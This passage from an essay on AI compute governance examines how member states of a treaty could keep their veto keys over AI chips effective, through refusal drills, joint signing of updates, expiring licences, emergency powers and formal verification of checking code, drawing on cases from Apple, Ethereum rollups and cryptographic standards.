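In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), independent researchers Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce Apple's builds, so they tested the live service by sending it faulty credentials. Each device has a long-lived token that shows it may use Private Cloud Compute, and the published source code verifies the token's signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the service still answered, which suggests that the check was not switched on.

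The discrepancy had little effect on Apple's users, because a request still needed a valid token of another kind and the skipped check mainly supports future measures against abuse. On a chip that enforces a veto, the same discrepancy would let anyone issue commands. The researchers did not establish the cause, which may be a setting stored outside the compiled code. A state could miss such a setting even if it had reproduced the build perfectly.

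Correctly identified code can also be faulty. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, reports a flaw that let an attacker write files with the highest system privileges. Attestation does not protect against such a flaw, because a faulty release still matches its own fingerprint.

### Refusal drills

Dittmar and colleagues found the missing check by giving the system something it should have rejected. Member states could test their veto keys the same way with a refusal drill, in which a member withholds its signature from a test command and sees whether the system stops.

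The drill has to make that member's signature decisive. Under the 5-of-7 rule, four other states would first sign a command to switch off a few chips for a minute, and the chips should reject it. They would also reject it if someone had deleted the member's key but left the threshold at five, so the member then adds its own signature, and the chips should accept the command. If both steps go as expected, the key still counts. The second step would also fail if the member held a share of a divided private key and that share no longer worked.

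A third command, with four genuine signatures and one forgery, would test whether the chips verify signatures at all. To test the whole 5-of-7 rule, the members could try all 35 groups of four, which should fail, and all 21 groups of five, which should succeed. A computer could run these 56 commands in minutes once the governments have signed them.

The test commands must look like real ones. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Firmware could similarly apply the full rule only to commands marked as drills. The members should use the ordinary shutdown command, on chips they pick at random and without warning the operators. Each command would need a short expiry time and a list of the chips it covers, so that nobody could reuse the signatures later or on other chips. The members should also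 test every type of command, since an exception for 72-hour suspensions would not show up in a drill of permanent shutdowns. Where silence counts as consent, the state has to object and then wait until the deadline passes to see whether its objection stops the command.

Drills interrupt computing for a few minutes, and they can also be politically difficult to arrange. A state needs four others to sign, and members that had secretly disabled its key would have a strong motive to claim they were too busy. A treaty could solve this by giving each member the right to demand a set number of drills a year and treating a refusal to take part as a breach.

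A successful drill is good evidence about the command path on the chips that took part. Attestation can extend the result to other chips if they report the same code and stored data, and to later dates if the reports stay the same. But the drill can't reveal a separate path that it doesn't use. If two of the vendor's officers could still sign firmware without the states, the chips would still reject four signatures, accept five and pass all 56 tests, because nobody used the officers' keys during the drill.

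### Paths nobody has used

The states' engineers have to read the design to find such a path, looking for every piece of code that can change the signer list and every key the chip accepts when it starts. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be small and open source partly for this reason. They think a processor's existing firmware and logical design are fairly easy to verify after the fact, but its physical defences are much harder to verify.

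Even a published design can contain a hidden way around the keys that members cannot rule out. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers. The method relied on two published constants, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Nobody could tell from the published standard whether anyone had kept such a number. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the device together and make one another justify every choice.

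The states would also want to know whether anyone has already signed an update in secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone can easily prove an update was signed by producing the signature. Proving that nobody signed one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. A signature is a short string of data, so its owner could keep it hidden for years.

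Each hardware security module, including backups, would need to keep a tamper-resistant record of everything it had signed. Evidence from one of the two sites that hold the DNS root key, for example, would not show what had been signed at the other. When a rule requires several signatures, evidence is needed only from a group large enough to block an update. If three of the seven states could show that none of their devices had signed an update, the other four could not have reached the required five signatures. The vendor's path requires two of three officers, so it would be enough to show that two of their keys had not been used to sign the update, as long as the vendor had disclosed every copy of those keys.

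Chips that accept only logged releases would make this proof less important, because they would reject a secretly signed update until its signer published it in the log. The rule has to apply from the first code the chip runs. Many devices have a recovery mode for repairing broken firmware, and if that mode accepts the vendor's signature without checking the log, it can still install a secretly signed update. All these checks also require a chip to examine, so they cannot reveal a hidden data centre whose chips never had the members' keys.

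## Putting updates under the members' veto, and what that costs

Inspections and refusal drills can show a state that its key has stopped working, but only after someone has disabled it. To prevent that, the members need a design in which no one can change the checking code without them. They could require their own signatures on updates, make the code unchangeable, delay upgrades, or make the chips' permission to run expire. Each of these also makes it harder to change the code for a good reason, usually to fix a flaw.

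### Signatures for updates as well as commands

The simplest remedy is to require at least as many states to sign an update as to sign a command. In the seven-state authority, a chip would install new firmware only if five states had signed it, and the same rule would cover changes to the signer list and the number k. Two officers of the vendor could no longer switch off a data centre on their own, and four states could no longer replace an opponent's key with one of theirs.

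The members would also have to decide whether the chips should require the vendor's signature on updates in addition to those of five states. If they do, the vendor can block any repair, and so can a government with power over the vendor. If the states' signatures are enough, five states can install code from a company that has never worked on the chip.

A lower threshold for minor updates is risky because a chip cannot check what code will do. If security fixes need three signatures and rule changes need five, three states could sign a rule change and label it a fix. The higher threshold holds only if the signer list, the number of signatures required (k) and the code that reads them are in memory that ordinary firmware physically cannot overwrite. Otherwise the lowest threshold for any firmware applies to everything.

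Five states could still sign an update that abolishes the 5-of-7 rule, so the members might want to require six or seven signatures for changes to the rule itself. If the rule is part of the ordinary firmware, every patch would then need that many. Suppose each state has a 90% chance of reviewing and signing a patch within a week, independently of the others. The chance of getting enough signatures in time is 97% if five are required, 85% if six are, and 48% if all seven are. These figures assume that every state wants the patch. If one government wants to keep the flaw that the patch fixes, it can block a seven-signature update indefinitely by refusing to sign.

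A member might also ask the treaty to require its own signature to delete its key, much like DNSSEC's rule for revocation. The treaty would then need an exception for lost keys, perhaps letting the other six members jointly replace the key after long public notice.

Requiring a threshold of members to sign each update stops the vendor from using one to bypass the veto and prevents most forms of key retirement, provided that the requirement covers every component that can alter the checking code and any recovery mode. It doesn't affect the next generation of chips or protect a state that signs code its engineers haven't understood.

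### Code that nobody can change

Apple has removed its own ability to update one of its security systems. iCloud Keychain stores users' passwords, and Apple keeps encrypted records for recovering them. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* explains that groups of hardware security modules (HSMs) guard these records. To recover the passwords, a user must enter a security code. Each HSM separately checks that the user has not made too many attempts, and the group releases the record only if a majority agree. The group destroys the record after the tenth failed attempt.

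Anyone who could change the HSMs' firmware could remove the limit and try every possible code. Apple states that the access cards needed to change the firmware have been destroyed. If someone tries to alter the firmware or access the private key that protects the records, the HSMs delete that key.

This prevents even Apple from updating the HSMs already in service. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI could ask Apple for a signed file that removed the limit on passcode guesses because Apple was able to sign one. If a court made a similar request about the key vault, Apple could not comply using those HSMs.

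Apple could still buy new HSMs, load them with different firmware and direct users' devices to them, because it also writes the devices' software. Outsiders also have to take Apple's word that no card survives. An AI authority could do better by inviting every member to watch the cards being destroyed, as volunteers watch the ceremonies for the DNS root key. The members would still have to find out whether the HSMs' manufacturer had kept another way to change the firmware.

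Apple can accept such a drastic design because the damage is usually small. If the HSMs delete their key, the affected users lose their recovery records, but Apple notifies them and they can enrol again. An AI chip with a flaw in its fixed checking code would keep that flaw until its owner replaced the chip. If a chip destroyed its keys when someone tampered with it, a saboteur could also disable it without any member's signature. A data centre's owner can always cut the power, but can restore it later.

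### Time to leave before an upgrade

Ethereum's developers have a lot of experience with delaying upgrades. Rollups such as Arbitrum One process transactions separately and post the results to Ethereum, where a contract holds the users' money. Anyone who can upgrade this contract can take the money, so users want to know how much warning they will get before an upgrade. L2BEAT, the research group that votes in the Arbitrum DAO, grades rollups partly on this.

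Under L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a rollup reaches Stage 1 only if users have at least seven days to leave before an ordinary upgrade takes effect. Stage 2 requires 30 days, even for upgrades that the users' own governing body has approved. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* defines this "exit window" as the delay before the upgrade minus the time it takes to leave. If an upgrade takes effect after 30 days and a withdrawal takes seven, users have 23 days to decide.

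The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw after three months' notice. If an AI treaty copied that rule and delayed firmware updates by 60 days, the exit window, which is the delay minus the notice period, would be about minus 30 days. A state that gave notice on the first day of the delay would still be a member when the update took effect.

#### Emergency exceptions

L2BEAT allows emergency upgrades without a delay. At Stage 1, a Security Council can make them if it has at least eight members and at least 75% of them must approve. Unlike flexHEG's update check, L2BEAT counts several keys held by one organisation as a single member. At Stage 2, the council may act only on errors that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs of contradictory results.

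The Stage 1 exception is broad. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* still listed Arbitrum One at Stage 1 in April 2026, the month its council moved the stolen ETH. The Stage 2 rule would have barred the council from doing so, because the theft did not come from an error in Arbitrum's own code.

IPTF, a group within the Ethereum project, cites a 2025 study, *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, which found that 86% of 129 rollup projects allowed instant upgrades, leaving users no time to exit first. IPTF points out that an operator with this power can also remove the mechanism that lets users exit. A delay on a chip would have the same weakness if an update could shorten it.

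#### How long the delay should be

L2BEAT has also worked out the length of a related delay, the challenge period, during which anyone can dispute a false report of a rollup's balances before Ethereum accepts it. The usual minimum was seven days, with six for detecting a hostile majority among Ethereum's validators and organising a new version of the network without them, and one for filing the challenge.

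In April 2026, L2BEAT cut the minimum challenge period to five days for Stage 1 rollups and kept it at seven for Stage 2. It reasoned that Stage 1 users already face a more likely danger, which is that a council can upgrade the rollup instantly. One of the five days allows for an attacker who bribes validators to exclude a challenge, and the other four allow for network failures. Four days is eight times the 12-hour upper bound that Buterin had proposed based on the worst failures in Ethereum's history.

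An AI authority could set its delay in the same way. If each government needs a week to compile the new firmware and compare the result with the vendor's file, three weeks to study the changes, and two weeks to reach a political decision, the shortest useful delay is six weeks plus the time it needs to leave.

The length of the delay also depends on the clock that measures it. L2BEAT found that Arbitrum One's challenge period was only six days and eight hours, because a setting was based on Ethereum adding a block every 13 seconds when the interval had fallen to 12. A chip would have to measure the delay with its own clock, so the members would need to protect that clock as carefully as the signer list.

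#### What leaving would mean for a state

An exit window is less useful if leaving is expensive or difficult. *Beyond Stage 2*, an essay on an Ethereum forum, argues that even 30 days can be too short because withdrawing may cost too much, applications may limit withdrawals, and some assets exist only on the rollup.

Leaving would protect a state less than it protects most rollup users, who can move their money to Ethereum, where the rollup's operators have no power over it. A state that left the authority would still own chips that ran the authority's firmware and needed its licences. The treaty could promise to unlock the chips of any state that left, but then a member that wanted to train forbidden models could get its chips unlocked just by giving notice. Without such a promise, the 60-day delay mainly gives a state time to bargain, and a determined majority can wait until it ends.

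### Permissions that run out

Members can also protect their keys by making the chips depend on expiring licences. If someone finds a way to command the chips without the members, the members stop signing licences and the chips stop working when the current ones expire, so whoever bypassed the members gains little.

This works only if whoever bypasses the keys cannot also remove the licence check. If the check is part of the firmware, one update can do both. Petrie's design avoids this problem because its thousands of security blocks are circuits, which an update cannot change.

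Petrie describes a usage allowance in each block that starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the computation. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Someone who wanted to run the chip without a licence would have to disable most of the 10,000 blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them, whereas an attacker normally needs to get past a computer system's defences only once.

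Another weakness is that Petrie leaves approval by several parties to future work. If the members shared one private key, five of the seven could still shut out the others by redistributing its shares. This would leave the public key in the circuits unchanged, and a fixed circuit can guarantee only that a particular key still counts, not who holds it.

It can also fail by stopping chips that should run. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places. A design flaw in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and nobody could patch it. If communications failed, the chips would run only until their licences expired, so Petrie would make licences last for days.

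Expiring licences, like any stop switch, do little for a state that fears losing its own chips. Letting any three of the seven states renew a licence would help such a state, but it would also let three states keep a chip running when the other four wanted it to stop.

### The full flexHEG scheme

For flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie combine unanimous approval of updates with firmware that expires after a set time, measured by the chip's internal clock. They suggest lifetimes of about one month for the first versions, when people are most likely to find faults, and longer ones, such as three months, once the firmware is stable. Lifetimes might have to be shortened again if AI development became so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

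Expiry forces owners to install new rules. Aarne and Petrie also considered voluntary updates, with each chip reporting its version and other states retaliating against anyone who fell behind. They worried that a state could quietly delay its own updates until the others had installed theirs, and then be the only one able to break the new rules.

#### Extending a version

If a majority of the approvers can extend the current version, no single approver can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign new firmware, but a group still can. With three approvers, any two could threaten to let the firmware expire unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to obtain stricter safety rules or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

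A low threshold makes it possible to extend the old rules secretly. One remedy would be to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two versions with conflicting lifetimes. The details still need research.

#### A permanent baseline

When its firmware expires, a chip could fall back to a baseline, a fixed set of computations that it will always allow, instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a chip run anything as long as it belongs to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world. They also suggest letting it run particular workloads that the authorities have approved as safe, such as answering questions with a specific model, and nobody could withdraw that approval.

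A good baseline would make expiry much less damaging and might make extensions unnecessary. States might also accept being outvoted on new rules if they could keep running their existing services. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept losing frontier research indefinitely, and they think a baseline would be too hard to build into the first versions of flexHEG.

The baseline's level is also hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne observe that a generous baseline leaves the authority little to govern, while a very strict one is almost the same as having no baseline. Member states also have to give the approvals jointly, because a state that could permanently approve its own workloads could exempt itself from the rules.

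#### Limits on future rules

The approvers might want to make some future rules impossible. Aarne and Petrie would like to forbid rules that put particular states at a disadvantage, but they see no precise technical way to express that.

A ratchet, which lets rules become looser but not stricter, is easier to create. The authority could simply not force updates, since owners would then install only the versions that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a major AI accident, the members might ban all large computations not shown to be safe, then add exceptions over the years.

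A ratchet protects a state that fears future abuse better than a veto key does, because it works even if every other member wants to tighten the rules. But it also leaves the members unable to respond to new dangers. As algorithms improve, a computation small enough to be harmless when the rules were written may later be enough to train a dangerous model.

Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement with no approvers, in which a chip owner commits chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot cancel the commitment. Rival states could make matching commitments and renew them well before they ran out, so that the others would have warning if a state failed to renew. This prevents one state from changing another's rules, but it gives no state a say over what the others do after their commitments end.

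### When a member does not want the repair

Aarne and Petrie's most serious warning is that an approver that has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign further updates. The other states' firmware would then expire and their chips would lock down, while the approver's chips kept running.

Extensions solve only part of this. Suppose six of the seven states discover that the seventh is exploiting a flaw and write a patch, but the seventh refuses to sign it. The six can keep their chips running by extending the current firmware, but that firmware contains the flaw, so each extension gives the seventh another three months to exploit it. A 5-of-7 rule for updates would let the six approve the patch, but then no single state could veto a change to the rules.

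The review process can make a flaw more dangerous. A vendor that finds a flaw normally keeps it secret until the patch is ready to install. Under a joint veto, it would have to send the patch to seven governments first, and their engineers could find the flaw by comparing the new code with the old. Several of those governments have intelligence agencies that collect such flaws. If the review took three weeks and owners could keep using the old firmware for another three months, someone who learned of the flaw on the first day could have nearly four months to use it.

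That delay looks worse now than it did when the flexHEG proposals appeared in April 2025. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs and that the standard defences are no longer enough. Anthropic's model Claude found faults in widely used software libraries that had gone unnoticed for years. Discoveries disclosed by AI companies also prompted the December 2026 warning about cryptography. If a fix took months to approve, the authority would be relying on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime.

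Members could also use AI to search the firmware for flaws before the first chip ships, and to review a patch in days instead of weeks. But faster review won't help if a government understands the patch and does not want it installed.

Permanent code is the extreme case, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, if a baseline misjudged the size of a cluster, an owner might join hundreds of supposedly small clusters into one large enough to train a forbidden model. The flaw would remain in every chip of that generation, and the approvers could not remove it even if they all agreed.

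### Emergency powers that expire

One response is to let a smaller group make urgent repairs under conditions that the chips enforce. L2BEAT's Stage 2 rule is a starting point, since it lets the council act quickly only when the system contains visible evidence of an error. A chip could run two independently written versions of the checking code and accept an emergency patch only after they had disagreed about the same set of signatures. This would prevent the group from treating a political quarrel as an emergency, but it would also prevent urgent repairs to any flaw that both versions shared.

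Emergency measures should also end automatically. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* compares how rollups handle pauses. On Scroll, a small group can pause the network indefinitely, so Scroll gave a minority of its Security Council the power to restart it. On a family of rollups that includes Base and OP Mainnet, the pause expires automatically. L2BEAT adds that the delay before an upgrade has to allow for the length of a pause. If users have seven days to leave before an upgrade and the operator can pause withdrawals for seven days, they have no time to leave.

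A measure that stays in force until someone reverses it is dangerous, as L2BEAT found with OP Mainnet. OP Mainnet's foundation could switch off the system that checks reports of users' balances and rely on trusted reports instead, and it did so after a bug in August 2024. L2BEAT had accepted this arrangement because ten of the 13 council members could reverse a false report within a week. L2BEAT later pointed out in its *Stages update* that if four members refused to act, the other nine would be too few to reverse the report. The high threshold that made the council hard to misuse also allowed those four to stop it from acting when users needed it.

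L2BEAT therefore proposed that a Stage 1 rollup should keep its users safe even if its council never acted again. One participant objected that this requirement belonged in a later stage, because it meant designing for the disappearance of governance instead of for an honest majority. The equivalent test for an AI authority would be what the chips do if the members stop responding. Chips with expiring licences would stop working, while chips under a ratchet would keep running under the old rules.

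Making emergency patches expire doesn't settle the dispute when a member is exploiting the flaw and refuses to sign the fix. Suppose a patch lasts 14 days and then needs the normal signatures. If the chips return to the old firmware when it lapses, the flaw returns too. If they lock down, the member that refused to sign has shut down everyone else. If the patch stays in force, the emergency group has changed the code permanently. The least bad option depends on what the members fear most, so they would have to choose before they knew which of them would be exploiting the flaw.

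### A small fixed core

The members could reduce the number of contested repairs by protecting only a small part of the firmware. This core would contain the signature check, the signer list, the threshold and the rule for changing them. Any change to it might need all seven signatures and 60 days' notice. The rest of the firmware, including the code that measures training runs or sends data over the network, could change with five signatures and little delay.

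The core would have to control the hardware directly. If other firmware could start a large training run without calling the core, it would not matter how well the members had protected the signature check. Petrie's security blocks solve this by performing an essential part of the computation themselves.

A core can block a forbidden computation, but it can't make the chip do useful work if the rest of the firmware has halted. If three states could approve quick patches to the ordinary firmware, they could approve one that stopped the chips. The approval threshold for those patches therefore has to be at least as high as the one for shutdown commands, unless the core can restart the previous version when a new one fails. Restarting the previous version would also bring back any flaw in it.

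Even a small core will need changes eventually. The members would most want to keep the signature algorithm unchanged, but the recent doubts about elliptic curves show that it can become unsafe on short notice. The designers could include two unrelated algorithms from the start and require valid signatures under both. An attacker would then have to break both, and the members would have time to plan a replacement after one failed.

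### Proving that the checking code is correct

The members would need fewer repairs if they could show, before installing the code, that it had no flaws. Formal verification does this with mathematical proof. An engineer writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input. A second program, the proof checker, verifies each step of the proof.

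For the flexHEG update check, the central requirement fits in one line. Let L be the signer list, f the new firmware, H(f) its hash and S the signatures that arrive with it. The engineers would have to prove that, for every f and S:

accept(f, S) = true ⟹ |{i ∈ L : S contains a signature on H(f) that is valid under the key of i}| ≥ k

The chip accepts firmware only if at least k different listed signers have validly signed it. Seven governments could debate this one-line rule much more easily than thousands of lines of firmware.

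Until recently such proofs were rare because they took so much work. According to Anthropic, verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI can now write the proofs, and nobody has to trust it to get them right. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. The checker is a small program that engineers have also verified.

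In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced the largest demonstration so far, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs are about the compiled code. This would be valuable to an authority because they would also rule out any change by a dishonest compiler that violated the proved property.

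EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is a substantial result because many serious attacks exploit memory errors. But a program that accepted five forged signatures and then finished normally would also meet that standard, so an authority would need a proof of the stronger requirement above.

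It would also have to check that the requirement means what the members think it means. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics of the company's VEIL system. The work uncovered a bug and took only one to two times as long as writing the paper. But a mistake in the definitions, which the checker did not verify, had weakened one theorem. Claude happened to prove the stronger version that the paper claimed, although the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct's staff found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

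Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI-written proofs could let defenders stop racing to patch each new vulnerability. That would help an AI authority more than most organisations, because several governments must sign each of its patches. The approach is more plausible for a small core of software than for all the software in a data centre. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter astrangeattractor, describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk place to start and recommends other protections for larger ones.

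Proofs might provide some of the limits on future rules that Aarne and Petrie found hard to write. Each limit would have to be precise, such as "this update leaves the signer list and k unchanged", because a ban on unfair rules is too vague to prove anything about. The members could agree to sign ordinary updates only if they came with a proof of that statement. Each government would run its own checker, which should be practical even though Claude's proofs averaged about 1.5 million lines per library. A small processor on the chip might struggle to check a proof of that size, so the agreement would depend on enough governments refusing to sign updates that lack one.

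A proof of the update check would also leave several ways to bypass the veto. Two names on the signer list could belong to one government, and the proof would still hold. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who briefly disturb a chip's power supply so that a signature check wrongly succeeds, which a proof about an idealised processor does not cover. The proof also assumes that nobody can forge a signature. If someone learned to forge one, the chip would install their firmware even though the proof was still valid.
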